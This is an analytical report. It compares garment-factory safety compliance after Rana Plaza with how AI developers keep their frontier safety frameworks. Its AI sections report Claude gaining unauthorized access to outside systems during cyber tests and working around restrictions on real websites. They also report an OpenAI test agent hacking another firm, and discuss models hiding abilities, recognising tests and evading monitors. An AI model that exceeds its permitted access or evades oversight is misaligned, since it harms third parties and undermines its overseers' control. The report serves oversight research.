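By May 2017, factories had fixed 77% of the hazards found in their first inspections, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report May 2017*. Later that year, FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* put the figure at 80%. Of more than 1,600 factories, 665 had completed at least 90% of the required repairs, but only 120 had completed all of them.

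Meanwhile, factory owners were challenging the Accord in court. After a ruling by Bangladesh's highest court and a negotiated transition, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the Accord's local staff and inspections on June 1, 2020. Factory owners help run the council alongside brands and unions, whereas the 2013 agreement gave suppliers only an advisory role. The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left* quotes a labor activist saying the council inspected too few factories during the pandemic.

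The repairs have taken far longer than planned. In late 2023, about 877 of 1,792 factories were behind schedule, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Quarterly Aggregate Report*. By October 2025, 655 of 1,885 factories, or 35%, had completed every repair from their first inspection, according to the council's *RSC Monthly Report October 2025*. Inspectors had first visited many of the factories that had not finished more than a decade earlier.

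The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) states that, by June 30, 2026, inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories and confirmed repairs to 81% of the hazards. The measure has changed since 2017, so the 81% does not show a lack of progress since then. The 2017 figures included repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet checked, and they covered only hazards from first inspections. The closest equivalent for 2026 is 87%. Even this comparison is rough, because the group of factories has changed and the council revised its calculation in January 2026.

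The totals also hide large differences between kinds of repair.

| Hazard | Confirmed repaired | Including repairs awaiting a check |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical, all kinds | 92% | 95% |
| Escape routes | 75% | 89% |
| Structures that need strengthening | 74% | 79% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers | 13% | 73% |

Engineering standards cover every row, so cost and difficulty are more likely than precise wording to explain these differences. By late 2017, about 95% of factories had removed lockable exits, which takes little more than a decision. A sprinkler system requires pumps, pipes, a water supply and a lot of money. One supplier told the International Accord, in *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*, that it could not finance a fire detection and protection system until the Accord paid 75% of the cost and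 arranged an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. The testimonial describes a factory that was willing to do the work but lacked the money, though it may not be typical, since the Accord chose to publish it.

The figure for boilers is low mostly because regular follow-up inspections began only in June 2025. Inspectors had found 641 boilers with critical defects, and by June 2026 factories had repaired 51% of these and shut down the other 49%, some permanently. When a hazard is urgent and factories can remove it by shutting equipment down, they can comply fully even while thousands of smaller repairs remain unfinished.

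The program is still growing. In September 2026 the International Accord, which now covers Bangladesh and Pakistan, announced that 300 brands had signed, more than ever before. These brands buy from over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers. The same month, a gas cylinder explosion and fire killed people at a textile factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka. Repair rates count hazards and do not measure how many workers die or are injured.

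### Why did the Accord achieve more than ordinary audits?

Loblaw's audits at Rana Plaza are a useful comparison with the Accord because both covered garment factories in Bangladesh. The audits did not check the building's structure, and nobody followed up on the violations they found. Under the Accord, brands paid for the program, engineers inspected the buildings, the public could read the reports, and a brand that ignored a report was breaking a contract.

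Factories got all of these changes together, so the repair figures cannot show which mattered most. The figures do suggest that public repair plans with deadlines were not enough alone, since every factory had one and about half were still behind schedule in 2023. The duty to drop a supplier also works better when a factory refuses to make repairs than when it keeps making slow progress, because if a factory that has finished 90% of its repairs is dropped, its workers would lose their jobs.

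A group of factories outside the program, where Bangladesh's government oversaw repairs, had completed only 54% of the work on average, according to The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*. These factories also had engineering inspections and repair plans, so inspection and exact instructions do not seem to have been enough. But many probably had less money and fewer large customers than the Accord's factories, so the gap cannot be entirely due to the contract, although the contract also got its force from access to large customers.

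### What happened to workers' pay?

Safety repairs could leave workers worse off in other ways if factories recovered the cost from wages. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, studied how garment workers fared after Rana Plaza, using six rounds of Bangladesh's national labor force survey from 2003 to 2016. They compared garment workers with a "synthetic control," a weighted mix of other industries. They chose the weights separately for men and women so that the mix resembled the garment industry on wages, working conditions and other outcomes, as they explain in a column for VoxEU.

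Summaries of the study agree that working conditions improved but differ on pay. The research library Evidensia, summarizing a working-paper version, reports that women's wages rose at first but had fallen by 20% by 2016. The share of women with a contract also fell by 19 percentage points, a sign that job security had declined. According to this summary, employers offset the cost of better conditions, such as sick leave, by paying less to women who earned above the new minimum wage. But Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, summarizes the journal version and describes the improvement in both wages and conditions as dramatic. It is therefore not safe to conclude from the 20% figure that workers paid for the better conditions.

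Neither version isolates the Accord's effect. The survey covers garment workers in general, and the minimum wage rose and orders shifted away from small subcontractors in the same years. Lower pay is still a serious possibility, because Anner found that buyers paid Bangladeshi suppliers less per garment over much of this period. If buyers did not cover the cost of repairs, owners or workers had to.

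### Are buildings easier to fix than rights?

The Accord may have succeeded because it took on an unusually easy problem. Structural repairs last after the engineer leaves, while a manager who stops threatening union members can start again a month later. Owners also have less reason to resist adding a staircase than to resist a union. The Fair Labor Association's records are consistent with this explanation, since factories corrected about twice the share of safety violations as of freedom of association violations.

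Recent events in Bangladesh also fit this pattern. While the repairs continued, the government fell behind on a plan for labor reform. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh's roadmap is stalling*, based on an ILO report from March 2026, notes that negotiations on a new minimum wage, due to finish that year, had not begun. Lawler's *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after protests over the minimum wage, campaigners were asking brands to support the workers.

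But buildings were not easy to fix before 2013, when brands relied on codes and audits. The Accord also gave workers some rights. They could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay, and could complain confidentially to the Safety Inspector. Workers or their unions chose at least half the members of each safety committee. IndustriALL, one of the two global unions that signed the Accord, counts more than 1,831 resolved complaints. As a signatory, it has an interest in the program's reputation, and its count leaves out workers who were too afraid to complain.

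Mirdha's *RMG Sustainability Council expands mandate beyond safety* reports that the council has decided to monitor wages, contracts, discrimination and freedom of association as well as safety. This may allow a better test of the argument that buildings are easier to fix than violations of workers' rights. The argument will be much stronger if those violations remain uncorrected under the same organization that oversaw the building repairs. The test will be imperfect, because the council gives factory owners more influence than the original Accord did.

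### When the state or local groups can enforce

Hewlett-Packard's suppliers show that similar rules can work in one country and fail in another. In *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues examined 484 audits from 2005 to January 2009 and visited 45 factories in seven countries. Their main comparison covered 137 factories in 12 countries that auditors had inspected at least twice.

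Between the first and last audits, compliance rose from 39% to 58% on occupational safety but only from 22% to 30% on working hours, and it stayed at 57% on wages. Compliance on freedom of association reached 95%, but the code required factories to respect this freedom "in accordance with local laws." Chinese law does not allow independent unions, so a factory could comply even though its workers had no right to form one.

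At the last audit, the share of labor rules that factories followed was about 26 percentage points higher in developing countries such as Mexico and Thailand than in China, and about 40 points higher in high-income countries than in China. These estimates account for the number of audits, the factory's importance to Hewlett-Packard and several other characteristics, none of which clearly predicted labor compliance.

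The capability-building result supports only limited conclusions. The study tested one program, in which managers from 24 Chinese suppliers received 40 days of training away from their factories. The estimated benefit for labor compliance was 4 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 20. Nike's lean production program was a different kind of help because it changed how factories worked.

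Fieldwork suggested how a country's institutions affect whether factories follow precise standards. Chinese law set an exact overtime limit of 36 hours a month, but managers said local officials had assured them that nobody would enforce it until overtime reached nearly three times that amount. Auditors could find the violation, but the factory had little to fear from the state.

In Guadalajara, Mexico, auditors found that electronics factories were testing job applicants for pregnancy and repeatedly rehiring agency workers on short contracts to limit their benefits. Under pressure from Hewlett-Packard, employers agreed to settle complaints with a local labor rights group, CEREAL. It handled more than 4,000 claims, usually within one to three months, while the courts took one to three years. By 2009, none of Hewlett-Packard's Mexican suppliers were violating the code's rules on agency workers.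 These violations concerned workers' rights, so the case is evidence against the view that private rules can improve only physical conditions.

A Chinese supplier responded to a similar audit by setting up a branch of the official union, with one of its own human resources managers in charge. A year later, the factory was still underpaying workers for overtime. By then 6% of the workforce had joined the union, and only three of the 16 workers auditors interviewed knew it existed.

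Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and countries differ in wealth and industry as well as institutions. More than half the factories in the main comparison were in China, so the statistical results largely reflect differences between China and the other countries.

*Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) compared more countries, using 44,383 audits of 21,836 suppliers in 47 countries from 2004 to 2009, all by one auditing firm. The audits found an average of 6.4 violations each of rules on subjects such as child labor, hours, minimum wages and safety. The table gives the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each characteristic.

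| Characteristic | Violations per audit |
|---|---|
| Press freedom in the supplier's country | 1.71 fewer |
| Legal protection of unions and bargaining there | 0.41 fewer |
| ILO conventions that country had ratified | 0.28 fewer (p = 0.07) |
| International campaign groups per person there | No clear difference |
| Social and environmental concern in the buyer's country | 0.99 fewer |
| Wealth of the buyer's country | 0.17 fewer |

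Press freedom had the strongest association with fewer violations, equal to about 27% of the average number. Toffel and colleagues suspect that journalists make abuses harder to hide and getting caught more damaging. The result for treaties is weaker, and governments may simply ratify conventions that their factories already meet. The finding about buyers' countries rests on few cases, because nearly all the buyers were in the United States, Germany or Canada.

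National institutions can make compliance more likely, but the same data suggest they explain at most a small part of the variation in violations. The variance was 2.58 between countries and 31.60 within them, so differences between countries made up about 8% of the total. Some of the variation within countries comes from auditors and chance, but much of it probably reflects real differences between factories with the same laws and newspapers.

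### What publishing the results adds

If a free press helps because it exposes violations, publishing audit results might have a similar effect. Better Work, a program that assesses and trains clothing factories, began publishing the names and violations of factories in Jordan and Vietnam on a website in 2016. It added Indonesia and Haiti in 2017 and Nicaragua in 2018. It published results for only some of its standards, including those on fire exits, overtime pay and child labor.

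Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards*, analyzed 5,330 assessments of 1,841 factories between 2015 and early 2020. They compared changes in compliance in the five countries with changes in Bangladesh and Cambodia, which were not on the website. The table shows how much more compliance rose, in percentage points, where Better Work published results, estimated with two versions of the difference-in-differences method.

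| Standards | Main method | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Unpublished, on the same subjects | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Unpublished, on other subjects | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Average compliance with the published standards was already about 91%, so a gain of 2.5 points is more than a quarter of the improvement still possible. Compliance with the unpublished standards improved at least as much, which the researchers interpret as a positive spillover. They had considered that factories might instead neglect whatever the public could not see.

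If standards improved equally whether or not they were published, some change other than publication could have caused the improvement in those five countries. Compliance had followed similar trends in the two groups of countries beforehand, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The study's margins of error also treat the factories as independent of each other, although Better Work introduced publication country by country. With only seven countries, the true uncertainty is probably larger. Cambodia was an imperfect comparison because it had its own disclosure website, though the estimated gains grew when the researchers counted Cambodia and Haiti as having disclosure throughout.

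Publication seemed to help most in well-managed factories. The researchers scored each factory's management from 0 to 13, based on whether it had adequate policies, assigned responsibility for them and checked for risks. For a factory that scored 0, the estimated gain on published standards was 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance. For a factory that scored 13, it was about 3.1 points. This agrees with Boudreau's trial, in which only the better-managed factories improved. But the pattern reversed when the researchers reclassified Cambodia and Haiti, so the evidence for it is weak. How much a factory's main buyer disclosed about its own supply chain made no measurable difference.

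### What the law requires of buyers

France, Germany and Norway have passed laws that require large companies to look for human rights risks in their supply chains. The European Union followed in 2024 with the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and narrowed it in early 2026. The directive requires companies to identify the most serious risks to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains, prevent or reduce the harm, and help remedy harm they have caused. It now applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual revenue, and to foreign companies with that much revenue in the EU. National authorities will be able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, but whether injured workers can sue depends on each country's law.

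Under the directive, companies may deal with the most severe and likely risks first, and critics fear that they will neglect the rest. Better Work's results give some reason to hope they won't, though that program kept inspecting every standard, including those it did not publish. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029.

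## What does an AI developer need in order to keep its safety commitments?

AI developers write precise rules for themselves, but like factory managers, they can follow them only if their organizations are able to. They set out these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. Twelve developers have one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

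### How a framework works

A safety framework starts with capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes as levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous without extra protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

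The developer then tests whether its models have reached a threshold. For cyberattacks, testers might give a model a simulated computer network and see whether it can break in.

If a model reaches a threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer applies safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. It also protects the weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

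Finally, someone has to decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make that decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect some of the company's directors. The decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind's framework also relies on internal judgment, has a thin section on governance, and provides little accountability to outsiders.

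### An exact promise and a loose one

One of the more exact promises in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, concerns models that the company uses internally but has not released. Some of these could pose much greater risks than any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed, because they might pursue unintended goals or could automate research. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of such a model "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" of this kind.

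Anthropic makes a much looser promise if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost: "We will make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard." The policy does not define "significant effort" or set a deadline, and it says Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model.

The 30-day period in the first promise is easy to check, but it begins only when the company determines that a model poses much greater risks. The policy sets no deadline for that decision and no number for how much greater the risks must be. If the company's tests miss a danger, it never has to publish an analysis. The promise also allows the company to keep using the model while it writes the analysis.

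To keep the promise in a way that serves its purpose, Anthropic needs tests that measure the danger, staff who can bring out the model's full capabilities, and enough time to run the tests before people depend on the model. The analysis must also cover how well the company would notice misbehavior or prevent theft, so its monitoring and security have to work. If the analysis turns out badly, someone must have the authority to delay or stop the model. Money can buy some of these capacities, but others require further research.

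| What the company needs | What money can buy | What awaits research |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that measure the danger | More tests, harder tasks, outside testers | A settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control |
| Staff able to bring out a model's full ability | Specialists and computing time | A reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do |
| Time before release | All of it, at the cost of lost sales and lost ground to competitors | Nothing |
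| Working monitoring and security | Logs, reviewers, hardware, access controls | Monitoring that a very capable model cannot evade; security against the strongest attackers |
| Someone with authority to delay | Nothing, because this depends on who holds power in the company | Nothing |

Anthropic's plans show that the strongest security is still a research problem. For models that could automate AI research, its policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. Google DeepMind's latest standard against misuse builds on level 2. Anthropic promises to fund "moonshot" projects that look for unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it had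 met its goal of launching these projects by choosing two and starting work. Launching them took money and staff, but it is uncertain whether they will produce the security Anthropic recommends.

### Can the tests measure the danger?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one of the most exact definitions in its policy. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. AI progress also meets the threshold if it doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

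The policy includes an example of what "twice as fast" means. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one year, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In general, if effective computing power grows by a factor of F in a normal year, the threshold is F².

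The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, if progress without AI slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, and AI tools brought it back to 9, AI would have doubled the rate, since 9 is 3 times 3. The threshold would still not be met, because progress would be no faster than before.

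Readers of the February 2026 version of this definition pointed out that it might refer to researchers' productivity instead of overall progress, so Anthropic clarified it in April. The company revised it again in July to settle cases like the invented one, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." The main difficulty, which better wording cannot remove, is that nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

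Tests of individual models have problems too. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure in METR's tests of public models. A developer can pay for harder tasks, but may have to replace them within months.

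METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and could not determine whether they had, even with extensive access to Anthropic's private data.

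Testing for misalignment, where a model has goals its developer did not intend, is harder still. A model that can recognize a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

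This means the favorable conclusion could stop being true as models become more capable, even if Anthropic keeps every promise. The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole AI field lacks settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests.

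### When time, staff or tools fell short

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. The October 2024 entry lists four ways the company fell short of the policy's exact requirements in its first year. For example, the company had promised to test its models every three months but finished one round three days late. It explained that the extra time had allowed its teams to get better at bringing out the models' abilities.

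The next two lapses concerned how the company ran its tests. The teams had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy with ones they considered better, without changing the policy's text. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability. Testers can ask a model to reason step by step before it answers, or let it try many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts. If its attempts are independent and the testers can recognize a correct solution, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

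1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A team that allowed only one attempt would report a 10% success rate, while a user who kept trying could succeed about two times in three. Anthropic judged that it probably had not underestimated its models substantially, and said it had begun tracking such omissions systematically. More staff and better procedures can largely solve this problem, at least if the model is not deliberately underperforming.

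Anthropic had also promised a safety margin that it could not measure. Under its first policy, a model that passed the tests was supposed to remain below the danger threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold. In one area the tests were not designed to establish this margin. Anthropic explained that it could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques, and it relied on rough estimates instead. More staff or another month would probably not have helped, because nobody had a method that worked.

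Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it loosened the rules. It extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with an informal estimate of how further development would affect a model's abilities. It also dropped the requirement to use a fixed list of tests, because its most accurate tests changed too often. The company said the three-month schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. If so, the exact deadline undermined the testing it was meant to ensure. But Anthropic wrote the targets, missed them, judged the consequences and chose the replacements, so its account needs outside confirmation.

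Haste can limit an investigation. For example, in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of Claude's work. It had AI agents do the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

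The search missed a group of transcripts. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first filter picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other incidents as serious as the four.

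Anthropic evidently had the tools for a much larger search, so haste and an incomplete picture of which tests had internet access probably limited the first one. The request for outside access also helped by leading staff to the missing transcripts. The larger search is reassuring about incidents Claude could recognize in a transcript, but less so about any it could not.

Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Any company can take this precaution immediately, without new research, but it may make some tests less realistic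 because a model without internet access can't show how it would behave online.

Other lapses concerned safeguards and monitoring. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further lapses from the same report, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot exercise by METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

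Most of these cases come from Anthropic because it publishes a lot about its own failures, so they are not evidence that it fails more often than companies that publish less.

### Who can delay a model?

OpenAI's handling of its upcoming model Astra shows that a company can act quickly on worrying test results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. From these results and experts' assessments, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. It paused parts of Astra's development, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported.

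OpenAI announced its next delay on August 18, saying it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily. The announcement followed a failure the month before, when an AI agent that the company was testing hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, and surprised officials. OpenAI also postponed a model release that month, citing a safety review. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

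These delays are evidence that leaders can hold a model back when they choose to, but a framework matters most when they don't want to. OpenAI's framework may leave them considerable discretion. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards do not specify how confident the company must be that a safeguard works. A leader who wanted to go ahead could call a weak safeguard sufficient without violating the framework.

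Anthropic has reduced its obligation to delay. Earlier versions of its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises about models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors do have such models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety, it promises to delay until it matches their safety measures. In other situations it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

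The company says it made the change because a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful competitors continued. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Critics see the change as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin lists the change among the company's failings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends it as necessary for flexibility and points to other safety decisions that cost the company money, such as strong filters against biological weapons.

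*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, takes a middle position. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but that the effect of the change will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors act. This is a good argument for dropping the sixfold buffer, which nobody could measure. It is a weaker argument for dropping the promise to delay, because a company can delay its own model, though it has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

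### What can outsiders check?

Three US states have begun to turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) covers the details for California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's audits.

| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
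| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may matter more.

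A reporting deadline has the same weakness as Anthropic's 30-day promise, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped it find the incident sooner, whether or not a law would have required a report.

Companies have also begun to write separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It covers risk levels, incident reports and who is responsible for what, while the company's Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal requirements. Calvin criticizes it for being weaker than the company's main policy and for having no binding rules on models used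 only inside the company. Some of a company's most important promises may therefore remain voluntary even if a state enforces the legal document.

Outside review is mostly voluntary too. Anthropic's policy requires a full review only when a risk report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information, though the trust can also request one. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Roughly once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures reduced the risk.

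METR's work at Anthropic went further than this minimum. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but as a result readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

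The annual audits in Illinois will test how much an independent auditor can establish. An auditor can confirm that a company published its framework, ran the tests it named and reported on time. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

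## How far do the factory findings apply to AI developers?

Researchers have often looked to other industries for advice on checking AI companies, and some have looked at factories. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 audit systems, from nursing homes to organic food, and drew on studies of supplier audits. They cite the finding by Short and colleagues that auditors report fewer violations at factories they have inspected before. They also cite a 2000 critique of labor inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The inspectors missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews. The reports were confidential, so outsiders could not check them.

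Raji and colleagues argue that a nominally independent AI audit may be no better than one the company does itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has little duty to act on the results. They wrote before any developer had published a frontier safety framework, so their examples are mostly hiring software, facial recognition and social media.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers frontier developers but draws its lessons from six other fields, including aviation and finance, not from factory labor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses nine audit systems from other industries to examine whether governments or private firms should audit advanced AI. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applies supply chain programs to the harms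 of making AI, such as child labor in cobalt mines. In that paper's argument, the developer is like a clothing brand, responsible for its suppliers. Under a safety framework, the developer is also like the factory, because it has to follow the rules itself.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) apply the idea of decoupling to technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics, and found that policies, practices and outcomes often did not match one another.

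These works are about audits and ethics programs. None of these researchers concluded that the factory findings apply to frontier safety frameworks; that is an inference from the factory studies.

### Where developers resemble factories

A developer can miss an exact target because it lacks the capacity to meet it. In Boudreau's trial in Bangladesh, the same law and threat improved only the better-managed factories. Anthropic's first-year lapses look similar. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said that coworkers were glad to help, but that leaders did not give them enough authority or resources. In a survey that the study cites, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. One ignored recommendation is enough to count, so the figure may sound worse than it is. Nobody has compared developers that have more capacity with those that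 have less, as Boudreau did with factories.

Release dates may put pressure on safety work at AI developers, much as delivery dates put pressure on working hours in factories. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, buyers enforce price, volume, delivery date and quality by contract but treat their codes as separate from the contract. Ali and colleagues found similar priorities in technology companies, where power centered on product launches and work that might delay a launch risked being dropped. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days.

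Suppose a model needs 100 person-days of safety testing, and five testers have 20 working days before its release. If training ends two weeks late and the release date stays the same, they have ten working days and can do only half the work. The company can skip tests, find five more testers or move the date. A factory with late fabric has similar choices, except that the buyer sets the delivery date. A developer sets its own release date, so it can give the testers more time if its leaders are willing to let competitors release first.

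The evidence for this likeness between factories and AI developers is thin. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. The interviews were also about AI ethics in general, and teams that test for catastrophic risks may have more power.

The evidence on the effect of who pays the auditor is much better. Short and colleagues found fewer reported violations when suppliers paid, and Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. AI developers can also influence auditors by controlling access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a tester who publishes harsh findings may lose access to the next model, so even an unpaid auditor has a reason to be lenient.

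A small market makes it even harder for auditors to stay independent. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor with six equal clients gets 16.7% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need at least ten equal clients to stay within the 10% limit, and only twelve developers have published frameworks.

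Finally, measurable results may improve even when a standard fails to achieve its purpose. Factory auditors found blocked exits more easily than harassment. Raji and colleagues report that critics accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of focusing on fairness and neglecting problems that are harder to formalize, such as privacy and whether the product works. *Auditing of AI* (2024) warns that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which gives people a false sense of security.

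An AI safety test can mislead without anyone cheating. A factory manager who keeps a second set of books knows he is deceiving auditors, but a developer can train a model to do well on a safety test and honestly believe it has become safer when it hasn't. The share of factory audits that are unreliable is therefore a poor guide to how often AI tests mislead.

### Where the comparison breaks down

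A clothing brand writes the rules for its suppliers and can take its orders elsewhere if a factory breaks them, whereas an AI developer writes its own rules and no single buyer has that kind of power over it. The difference matters because Gap's failing grades had no measurable effect on suppliers until Gap put their orders at risk.

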